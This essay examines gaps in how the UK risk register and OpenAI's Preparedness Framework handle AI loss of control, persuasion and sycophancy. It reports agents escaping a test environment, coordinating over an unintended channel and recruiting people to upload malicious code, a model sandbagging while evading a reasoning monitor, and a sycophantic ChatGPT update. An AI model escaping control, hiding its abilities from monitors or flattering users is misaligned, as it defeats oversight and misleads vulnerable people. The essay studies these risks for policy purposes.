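Officials treated AI mainly as something that makes other risks worse. For example, they said AI can automate cyber attacks, which makes them faster and lets less skilled people carry them out. Darren Jones, the minister who presented the register to Parliament, likewise warned that AI gives criminals new ways to attack. Both examples involve attacks directed by people.

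At each update, the owner of every acute risk must now show how chronic risks, including AI, could contribute to it or make it worse. This rule is sensible and should improve the entries on cyber attacks, whose owners have to consider how AI might help an attacker. But it only works for hazards that already have an entry, so it doesn't require anyone to consider how AI could cause harm without an attacker.

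The entry closest to loss of control may be digital resilience failure, which officials based partly on the global IT outage of July 2024. An AI agent that disabled important computer systems would cause some of the same disruption. But planners who read that entry will probably think of a faulty update that engineers can withdraw, not of software that keeps acting while they try to stop it.

Specialists had foreseen the hazard by the time the register came out. The head of MI5, the UK's domestic security service, had warned of "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* reproduces an exchange in which a member of the House of Lords quoted this warning to ministers. The government leaves some highly sensitive areas out of the public register, so the classified assessment might contain a loss-of-control scenario,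 though nothing in Jarvis's answer suggests that it does.

### What the choice of list changes

| | National Risk Register 2026 | Chronic Risks Analysis | AI risk register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public? | Yes | Yes | Apparently not |
| Loss of control | No known entry | Absent from the AI entry | Included |
| Scores | Likelihood and impact, 1 to 5 | None | Likelihood and impact |
| Owner | A lead department for each risk | None named for AI | Owners across government |
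| Next edition | "At appropriate intervals" | Before the end of this Parliament | Not announced |

Scores let ministers compare hazards. The national matrix shows a pandemic above a heatwave, but nobody can place loss of control on it. DSIT's scores might allow a comparison if the department used the same scale, but it hasn't disclosed whether it did.

Risk owners must write a scenario for their risk and plan the response, but the Chronic Risks Analysis assigns nobody these duties for AI. It lists examples of relevant work, such as the AI Security Institute's testing, and warns that these examples "may not represent current government policy".

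To run exercises, emergency planners need a scenario that describes how an emergency starts and how large it is, such as how many people lose power and for how long. The national register supplies one for each acute risk. The Chronic Risks Analysis offers a workshop method in which a mixed group picks several chronic risks, perhaps at random, and imagines how they might combine over the next 20 years or more. In the worked example, criminals use ransomware designed by AI, and companies can't hire enough people to defend themselves. The exercise is reasonable, but a company could follow the instructions and never discuss an AI system acting on its own.

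The government plans to hold its largest home defence exercise in decades, Operation ALBISTON SHADOW, in 2027, with ministers and hundreds of officials taking part. According to the Cabinet Office, it will test the response to hybrid attacks, which combine methods such as sabotage and hacking. The exact scenario is classified, so outsiders can't tell whether it includes AI agents.

The omission affects local planners most, because forums like Staffordshire's rely on the national scores. Loss of control has no national score, and a county council is badly placed to produce one.

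The government can fund work on a hazard that has no entry in its registers. It has committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and one to build a capability for responding to incidents involving AI agents. Rough (2026) describes the response capability in *AI safety* as the government's reaction to the incidents of summer 2026. Registers are supposed to prompt that kind of work before an incident happens.

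### The case for keeping AI on a separate list

Chronic risks are spread across society and persist for years, so officials think estimates of likelihood and impact are less effective for them. For the Chronic Risks Analysis, they reviewed the literature, held workshops on possible futures and mapped how risks could trigger one another. This approach suits most of what the AI entry covers. Job losses spread over 15 years don't need an emergency response, and a single likelihood score for them would mean very little.

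The argument is much weaker for loss of control. DSIT's register already records the likelihood and impact of AI risks, so officials have apparently managed to score them. The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) describes a study by outside researchers in which 64 experts used the UK's approach to assess five AI threats to Australia, including unreliable actions by AI agents. The study concluded that general-purpose AI threatened national security and that existing safeguards were inadequate. The experts' scores may be well off, but that is true of any scores for an event that has never happened at full scale.

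Officials can also argue that they plan for consequences, whatever the cause. If an AI agent shut down hospital computers, the hospitals would need the same paper records and spare staff as after any other outage. I think this is the best argument for leaving loss of control out of local plans, since a county can keep its hospitals running but can't contain an AI system.

It works less well nationally, and the government has partly conceded this. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office said a major incident involving AI agents "could play out quicker and wider" than the incidents governments are designed to handle, and that the response would need new expertise and capabilities. If so, existing plans for power cuts and cyber attacks won't be enough.

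### Would it be sudden or gradual?

Loss of control could happen slowly or quickly. Companies and governments might hand more and more decisions to AI systems until they could no longer take them back, without any single moment of emergency. That would be a chronic risk by the government's definition. If AI agents instead broke out of the systems they were running on and did serious damage within days, that would be an acute risk.

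The incidents of summer 2026 happened quickly. In his September statement, Narayan told Parliament that agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute itself had been left to work for hours or days and had done things their operators never intended. One agent exploited an unknown vulnerability to escape an isolated test environment. In one case, hundreds of agents coordinated over several days through a channel nobody had meant them to have. Some agents tried to get real people to act for them, for example by uploading malicious code.

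Narayan also gave reasons not to draw strong conclusions from the incidents. They all happened during testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced. Some test environments had been set up wrongly, and some models that had been told they were in a simulation kept acting as though they were after reaching the real internet. Standard security measures and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents. However, the affected organisations had all met their own countries' cyber security standards.

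This is good evidence for the milder variation of a register entry, like the one listed alongside the main scenario in the volcanic ash entry, but much weaker evidence about the worst case. Rough points out that people still disagree about what the risks of AI are, how likely they are, and whether an AI system far more capable than humans is possible. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report for Apollo Research, treat loss of control as a matter of degree, which seems more useful to a planner than asking whether it has happened yet.

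The government doesn't have to settle the dispute before writing an entry, because it already handles the same problem with climate change. Climate change is a chronic risk, but floods and heatwaves have their own scored entries, whose owners have to consider how the climate affects them. AI could likewise stay on the chronic list, with a separate acute entry for AI agents escaping control. The government could start from the summer's incidents and describe a scenario in which several hundred agents leave a test environment, reach outside systems and coordinate for days before anyone stops them. It would still have to judge how much damage followed, and its estimates of deaths and costs would be rough.

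An estimate of the likelihood would be even rougher. The AI Security Institute found that the length of cyber tasks AI models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the most recent models were well ahead of this trend. If the doubling continued for five years, the period the register uses for accidents, the length would double 12 times, an increase of about 4,000-fold. Five years is too long to rely on the trend, but an official who has to put a percentage on an AI accident over that period is still guessing about systems very unlike today's.

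That uncertainty is a fair reason to hesitate over a score, but it is also a reason to avoid a list that is updated slowly. The government plans a new Chronic Risks Analysis before the end of this Parliament, which can last until 2029, so four years could separate the two editions. At the institute's rate, task lengths would double nine times in that period.

More incident reports would help with the estimate, but the UK has no general duty to report incidents. *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in the country's AI safety arrangements. The first is that nobody has defined acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The government said in October that it would look at how organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses, and that it would consider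 loss of control in its planned changes to cyber security rules.

On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that humans must always retain control over AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The AI Security Institute had warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported. The UK Government (2026) says it updates its "range of risk products" dynamically, so an acute entry needn't wait for the register's next full edition.

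## Persuasion, which OpenAI stopped tracking in 2025

From December 2023 to April 2025, OpenAI had a rule against releasing a model that was too good at changing people's minds. Persuasion was one of four capabilities the company tracked under its Preparedness Framework. In April 2025, OpenAI rewrote the framework, set five criteria for what to track, and dropped persuasion. It didn't say which criteria persuasion failed to meet.

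### What the 2023 version required

In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit in autumn 2023, OpenAI named persuasion among the risks it planned to track, along with cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, and autonomy. The framework it published on 18 December defined four levels of persuasive ability (OpenAI, 2023).

| Level | How persuasive the model's output is | What worried OpenAI |
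|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Very little |
| Medium | Like an op-ed in a reputable paper, or a talk with an ordinary person | Scams, biased journalism, cheap campaigning |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | Large effects on elections |
| Critical | Able to get almost anyone to act against their own interest | Control of nation-states, theft of secrets |

OpenAI was mainly worried that a model could supply strong persuasion at almost no cost. It usually takes a lot of human effort, such as a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast.

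OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and could continue developing it only if it scored high or lower. OpenAI could not have released a model capable of swinging a national election until safeguards brought its score down to medium or lower.

OpenAI called the levels speculative but used them in August 2024 to rate GPT-4o medium for persuasion, the model's only rating above low. In the experiment behind that rating, the model's political writing was more persuasive than human writing in three of twelve comparisons.

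The 2023 framework also had a process for "unknown unknowns". OpenAI called its list of categories "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to keep assessing whether it needed another category, whereas in the UK's system a new risk gets in when a department proposes it. The 2025 version has a more general "holistic risk assessment", which draws on the company's own research and outside experts, and OpenAI periodically reviews the tracked categories. OpenAI could still find a missing hazard this way, but looking for one is no longer a separate task.

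### The five criteria

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets all five criteria below. The last column applies them to persuasion.

| Criterion | What it requires | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal pathway from the capability to severe harm | Passes |
| Measurable | Tests, existing or new, that closely track the potential for that harm | Disputed |
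| Severe | A plausible scenario that ends in severe harm | Fails if only direct harm counts |
| Net new | An outcome nobody could achieve at that scale or cost, or with those attackers, using the tools of 2021 | Passes on cost |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody can feasibly put right | Fails in most cases |

None of the criteria sets a minimum likelihood, so they don't exclude hazards just for being rare, as the UK's 1 in 100,000 cut-off did. But a hazard has to meet every criterion. An assessor who is 80% confident about each of five independent criteria should be only 33% confident that the hazard meets them all.

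In a one-sentence explanation for dropping persuasion, OpenAI said that the framework covers risks "meeting a specific definition of severe harms", and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". This probably means that OpenAI didn't consider persuasion severe enough, though it could also mean that persuasion failed one of the other criteria.

OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A manipulated election doesn't meet that definition unless it leads to such harm, for example by bringing to power a government that starts a war.

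OpenAI accepts a similarly indirect route to harm when it tracks AI self-improvement, the ability of a model to speed up AI research. It tracks this because a rapid acceleration could have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". If faster research can lead to harm, a captured government seemingly can too. The best reason to treat the two differently is probably that very fast research could outpace all of the company's other safeguards at once, which political propaganda wouldn't do.

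OpenAI's definition of harm hardly changed, so it can't by itself explain why the company stopped tracking persuasion. In 2023 OpenAI defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage or the severe harm or death of many people, and it tracked persuasion under that definition.

Whether persuasion is net new depends on how the assessor describes the outcome. Mass manipulation isn't new, since governments have long run propaganda campaigns. But a small group that holds a million tailored conversations for a few thousand dollars is doing something it couldn't have done in 2021, and OpenAI's wording explicitly allows for a new scale, kind of attacker or cost.

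Persuasion fits the last criterion least well. People usually change their minds slowly, and opponents can respond. It looks more like what the UK government calls a chronic risk than an acute one. The exception is a campaign aimed at a single date, such as an election. If investigators uncover an influence operation a month after the vote, the winner is already in office.

### Can anyone measure persuasion?

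OpenAI says Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, informed its criteria. Meta's four criteria were nearly identical to OpenAI's, except that OpenAI added "measurable".

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., December 2025) reports the biggest of several large experiments on AI persuasion. The experiment tested how far 19 models could change the views of nearly 77,000 people in the UK on 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and better prompting by up to 27%. The researchers estimated that a model with every advantage they tested moved people's views by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

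*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) tested the effect on voters. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters about 10 points.

The results differ on how much personal details help a model persuade. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal details about its opponent, it was the more persuasive side in 64% of the debates that weren't a draw. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personal details mattered much less than training and prompting.

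These are good measurements of how much a model can persuade a willing participant in one conversation, but they are much weaker evidence about a real campaign. Outside an experiment, most people would end the conversation, rival campaigns would reply, and a four-point change in attitude may not change any votes. OpenAI requires tests that "closely track" the potential for severe harm, and nobody knows how many points of attitude change would amount to severe harm.

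But OpenAI is more lenient with biology. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests behind the model's rating for biological and chemical weapons. One has 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. In another, the model predicts how well variants of a harmless virus shell will package. For three newer tests, OpenAI admits that "setting an indicative threshold for this task is difficult". It set those thresholds partly through internal discussion, along with a survey of 14 outside experts for each test.

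These biology tests are all proxies, because no one will build a pathogen to validate them. Persuasion researchers can at least observe changes of mind directly in consenting volunteers. The route to harm is better understood in biology, where OpenAI can identify hands-on laboratory skill as a bottleneck and test for it. By the standard OpenAI applies to biology, persuasion seems to pass the "measurable" test, though the threshold would be a guess.

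### OpenAI's reasons and its critics

OpenAI argues that many of the problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions. It points to its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, a group that develops technical labels showing where content came from, and to its support for bills on such labelling in Florida and California.

OpenAI now relies on three other measures instead of tracking persuasion, according to its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It publishes the Model Spec, a set of rules for how its models should behave. It also restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigates misuse, including covert influence operations.

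These are real safeguards, but they don't replace the 2023 thresholds, which applied to OpenAI before it released a model. A ban on political campaigning applies to customers who break it, usually after release. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI can release a model regardless of how persuasive it is, and doesn't have to assess this.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), a Fortune article on the change, included mixed reactions. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought the change was a mistake while models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a specialist in technology policy, objected that it ignored the people most exposed, such as children and those living under authoritarian governments. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe interpreted it as reclassifying persuasion as a matter for society and regulators or for the company's ordinary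 rules. An anonymous AI safety researcher thought it was reasonable to address disinformation through terms of service, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release.

Goldman and Kahn also reported a different complaint from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher. He said the company had quietly reduced its commitment to test fine-tuned models, meaning models with extra training for a particular purpose. The two texts support his claim. In 2023 OpenAI promised to run its tests on versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse. In 2025 it mentioned fine-tuning as something to do if, for example, it was going to release a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model.

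Adler's point also applies to persuasion, though he wasn't discussing it. If special training can raise a model's persuasive effect by half, a test of the ordinary version will underestimate how persuasive a determined campaigner could make it.

### The hazards OpenAI studies but doesn't track

OpenAI's 2025 framework has an intermediate list, called research categories, of five capabilities that don't meet the five criteria but could still "cause or contribute to severe harm".

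| Research category | The worry | Why OpenAI doesn't track it | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | A model carries out a long attack without human direction | Immature account of how harm would happen | Report on safeguards against misalignment |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | A model copies itself, gathers resources and resists shutdown | The same | Make it a tracked category |
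| Sandbagging | A model deliberately underperforms on tests | Probably no direct harm | Better tests, or assume a higher score |
| Undermining safeguards | A model deceives or sabotages its overseers | Probably no direct harm | Show that safeguards would still hold |
| Nuclear and radiological | A model helps someone build a weapon | Needs classified information to study fully | Stronger safeguards, agreed with the US government |

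The entries marked "probably" are inferences from OpenAI's general description of the list. The list includes capabilities that cause no harm themselves but could defeat the safeguards against other hazards.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a hazard that is left off only because it is hard to measure. OpenAI tracked them in 2023, and it doesn't deny that they could kill thousands of people. It moved them out of its tracked categories because nobody can fully study the risk without secret information, and because an attacker would also need fissile material. The need for fissile material is a good reason to think the danger is small, but the need for secret information is closer to the Japanese disaster panel's reason for leaving out earthquakes that had no fault model.

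A capability loses its thresholds when OpenAI makes it a research category. OpenAI tests tracked capabilities at each major deployment, and it can't deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until it has reduced the risk sufficiently. For a research category, OpenAI promises to work on the science, review the findings periodically and publish summaries "where feasible". The table lists only potential responses, and the one for replication is to start tracking it.

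The difference had practical consequences in August 2026, when OpenAI determined that its model Astra might have reached "Critical", the top level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, even in-house, and kept many workloads paused until they met stricter security rules. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. Some of these measures were also a response to the Hugging Face break-in, but the threshold had given staff a written reason to stop work.

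When researchers told Astra to sandbag, or deliberately do badly, on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the model's deliberate wrong answers. The monitor had caught nearly all such answers from the previous model. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

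Astra was following instructions, so the experiment shows that it can sandbag, not that it is inclined to. But OpenAI relies on test scores to decide whether a model has crossed its thresholds, and a model that could hide its ability might be rated too low in a tracked category. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the result. Its framework, however, sets no level of sandbagging at which the company has to hold a model back.

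The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found a related weakness in the tracked categories, which is that only cybersecurity triggers safeguards against misalignment, when a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. A High rating in biology triggers safeguards against malicious users. OpenAI's possible response for long-range autonomy would close much of that gap by requiring a misalignment report for a High rating in any category, but long-range autonomy is on the research list.

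Persuasion isn't on the research list either. This is harder to defend than taking it off the tracked list, because the only requirement for the research list is that a risk could contribute to severe harm, and it's easy to imagine an influence operation that does. OpenAI could have put persuasion there while working on better tests, and it gave no separate reason for not doing so.

Parts of the old category survived. In 2023 OpenAI counted tests of deception and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up access or information, as persuasion. In 2025 it listed deception under "undermining safeguards" and social engineering under "long-range autonomy". Most of what disappeared was the political part, in which people use a model to manipulate others on a large scale.

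### What other developers decided

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. In November, the company reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached it. DeepMind may have set the threshold in the wrong place, but it did set one and test a model against it, which weakens the argument that nobody can do this before release.

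Anthropic had considered persuasion and left it out of the commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy. In a footnote to the October 2024 version, it acknowledged the potential risks of highly persuasive models, said it was consulting experts, and explained that it didn't yet understand the capability well enough to include it. The footnote is easy to miss and sets no date for reviewing the decision, but it is close to an entry in a rejected-hazard log, and Anthropic gave a clearer reason than OpenAI did.

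Meta's February 2025 framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, but not persuasion. This isn't surprising, since its criteria were almost the same as OpenAI's. Because one company had borrowed from the other, their agreement is weak evidence that persuasion should be left out.

### Back on a list, without a score

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, mainly to show how the company meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. One of the four kinds of risk in the framework is harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference.

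The document's threshold for harm is also much lower. It covers risks such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion in damage, whereas the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

OpenAI defines three tiers of capability, with examples, for each of cyber attacks, weapons and loss of control. It has no tiers for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk. But it defined tiers for loss of control even though it calls most of them exploratory too, and in 2023 it defined four levels for persuasion.

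OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may suit manipulation better than testing a model beforehand. The argument has some merit, because the same essay can be honest campaigning or part of a deception, depending on who posts it and under how many false names, and no test of the model will reveal which. But monitoring starts only once the model is in use, and OpenAI can only watch its own services. OpenAI does both for cybersecurity, and testing for manipulation before release too would let the people doing the monitoring know how much there was to worry about.

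The new document didn't replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework. Two days later, the company rated Astra in the same three tracked categories: Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and below High for self-improvement.

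A revision of the framework is coming. OpenAI said in August that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and in late September its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* mentioned work on a framework to codify safety practices during training. The August plans concern monitoring, alignment and security, the areas where things had gone wrong that summer, and don't mention persuasion.

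## Sycophancy, which testers noticed and no evaluation measured

In April 2025, the month it stopped tracking persuasion, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and agreed with them far too readily, and the company withdrew it within days. Researchers had been measuring this tendency, called sycophancy, since 2022, and OpenAI's rules for its models forbade it, but no test in the company's launch process measured it. OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off.

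### What researchers had already found

In 2022, Perez and colleagues published test questions in which the user states an opinion before asking for the model's. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports how Google's PaLM models answered such questions. On topics with no correct answer, such as politics, larger models repeated the user's view more often. Increasing the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, from 8 billion to 62 billion raised sycophancy by 19.8%, and going to 540 billion added another 10%. Training the models to follow instructions also made them more sycophantic.

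Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. In one experiment they asked a factual question and then replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. In another, the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, which cut the accuracy of Meta's Llama 2 by up to 27%. OpenAI's GPT-4 resisted these suggestions best. The assistants also gave a poem or an argument more positive feedback when the user claimed to have written it.

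The researchers suspected that human ratings partly caused the sycophancy, since developers train assistants to produce answers that people rate highly. They analysed 15,000 pairs of responses in which people had chosen the one they thought better. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people chose. But no single feature changed the odds of being chosen by more than about 6%, and people also favoured truthful answers.

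Later work supports a weaker version of this explanation. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that models defer to a claim in the prompt even before developers turn them into assistants, while the tendency to drop a correct answer when the user objects mostly appears afterwards. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that people only slightly prefer responses that validate them, and that this preference is often strongest where agreement is appropriate, so a good test has to distinguish flattery from deserved agreement.

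OpenAI (2025) included a section headed "Don't be sycophantic" in the edition of its Model Spec dated 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update. It wrote there that the assistant should help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time", so the hazard clearly counts as foreseen. Sharma and colleagues had also published their test questions and code, which OpenAI could have used as a starting point for its own test.

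### The April update

OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in late April and a much fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. In the first, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second describes the training, the tests and the decision to launch.

In the last stage of training, the model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also added fresher data and changed the model's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

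OpenAI then reviewed the update in several ways, including an A/B trial, in which some users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with those of users of the old one.

| Check | What it covered | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good results |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide | Nothing about sycophancy, which they didn't cover |
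| A/B trial | Ratings, preferences and usage | The small number of users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing | How the model feels to an expert | Changed tone and style; it "felt" slightly off |

The testers hadn't explicitly reported sycophancy. Some were more concerned about tone and style, and OpenAI had to decide whether what it called "subjective flags" were enough reason to hold back an update with good results. It released the update because the users in the trial had responded well.

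The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. Late that night, to reduce the damage, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

### Why good results outweighed the testers' doubts

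Sycophancy was unlikely to meet the five criteria for a tracked category, so the relevant list was OpenAI's pre-launch checks, only some of which could block a release. OpenAI had tests for deception and hallucination (made-up facts), but used them more to follow progress than to stop a release. It had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while" and a research team was studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

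Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests a rule against holding back a release because of testers' doubts. The company considered doing so and decided the numbers were better evidence. In practice, a bad score on a safety test could stop a launch by itself, but the company weighed a tester's unease against every favourable score.

This would have been reasonable if the scores had measured the right thing, but the A/B trial mostly measured whether users liked the model. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy as including answers tailored to "look preferable" to evaluators without being any better. A trial that counts thumbs-up ratings could therefore favour the more sycophantic model.

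The trial also wasn't independent of the training, because OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals and then used the same kind of rating to check the result. If users rate flattery highly, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering and also raises its score in the trial. The testers were the only part of the review that didn't depend on user approval or a fixed set of questions, so OpenAI had reason to give their doubts more weight.

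### The tests OpenAI added

On 2 May, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as possible reasons to block a launch. It would do so based on rough measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

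OpenAI published its first sycophancy scores that August in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). In October, it added tests for emotional reliance and for mental-health emergencies such as psychosis and mania, and published the scores in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (lower is better) | GPT-4o: 0.145 | GPT-5's main model: 0.052 |
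| Emotional reliance (higher is better) | GPT-5, August: 0.507 | GPT-5, October: 0.976 |
| Mental-health emergencies (higher is better) | GPT-5, August: 0.273 | GPT-5, October: 0.926 |

In early trials with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common in GPT-5 than in the latest GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. This suggests that withdrawing the April update removed only the sycophancy it had added, and that the GPT-4o people used for months afterward still had plenty.

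The offline sycophancy result is weaker evidence. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5, so if similar graders produced both scores, the model had been trained to do well on the evaluation.

The October tests didn't exist when OpenAI launched the August version, so nobody could have known its score of 0.273 at the time. The score is low partly because OpenAI built the tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly. Clinicians who compared responses for OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) found a smaller improvement than the automated test did. They counted 39% fewer undesirable answers on mental health than from GPT-4o, whereas the automated test implies a fall of about 90% from the August version. The baselines differ, but the gap is a good reason not to rely on the automated score alone.

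OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and that 0.15% may be unusually attached to ChatGPT. Even with the 500 million users ChatGPT had in April, those shares would come to 350,000 and 750,000 people, but a small A/B trial would include few of them.

### Which tests can stop a release

OpenAI now runs the emotional-reliance and mental-health tests before a launch, but a worse score doesn't necessarily stop one. In November 2025 it released GPT-5.1 Instant, which did slightly worse on both than the October model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). The company noted that the new model still did better than the August version, and promised to investigate further. Its measurements from real use, which had wide margins of error, pointed to a slight improvement on mental health and a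 decline on emotional reliance.

The decision may have been right, since a slight drop from a high score can be noise. But without a published minimum score, an outsider can't tell how large a drop OpenAI would accept. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) refers to a "safety bar" without putting a number on it. The September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra describes a "blocking" evaluation, but it concerns alignment, and Astra had to pass it before OpenAI's own staff could use the model widely. The same card includes tests of emotional reliance for users under 18 but doesn't describe them as blocking.

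So the clearest basis for blocking a release over sycophancy is still OpenAI's general promise of May 2025. It's hard to check whether the company has ever acted on that promise, because it publishes these cards for models it releases, and an update that testers stopped might never get one.

OpenAI can also test a new model by having it write the next reply in past conversations and checking the results. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) argues that this lets evaluators cover realistic situations without anticipating every failure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the method predicted that disallowed mental-health responses would fall from about 0.03% to 0.02%. It would probably have helped in April 2025, but only if somebody had told the grader to look for flattery, because people still have to decide which faults to count.

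### What is established about harm, and what plaintiffs allege

OpenAI has admitted that the April update validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. In *Helping people when they need it most*, it also acknowledged that its systems had at times not behaved as intended in sensitive situations. There is also experimental evidence about sycophancy in general. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found both effects named in its title, and *From Preference Data to Personalization* cites related work showing that people can prefer and trust sycophantic advice about their relationships. None of this shows that the April update injured any particular person.

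In November 2025, plaintiffs filed seven lawsuits on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was too sycophantic, according to the Japanese case list 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, which cites an Associated Press report. The allegation concerns the original release of GPT-4o in May 2024, not the update that testers had doubts about a year later.

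More suits followed in 2026. A man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*). A mother blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death (CBS News, *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Eight state attorneys general sued the same week (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Another suit alleges that ChatGPT fed a woman's delusions about her husband and helped her plan his murder, and that OpenAI puts engagement before safety (Law360, *ChatGPT Murder Plot*).

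These are one side's claims. In a wrongful-death case over a US teenager, OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had encouraged the user to seek help, according to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*. Causation will be hard to prove in many of the cases, because people in distress may turn to a chatbot for the same reasons they come to harm. The suits do show that sycophancy, which OpenAI had no launch test for in April 2025, was a serious enough hazard to need one.

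### Would testers' doubts stop too many good releases?

OpenAI could reply that its testers' complaints about tone were informal impressions, which are often wrong, and that some people dislike any change. It could add that a company would release very little if it waited until every expert was comfortable. Users also disagree about what they want. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, found that some people value sycophantic responses as emotional support, and argues against eliminating them in every context.

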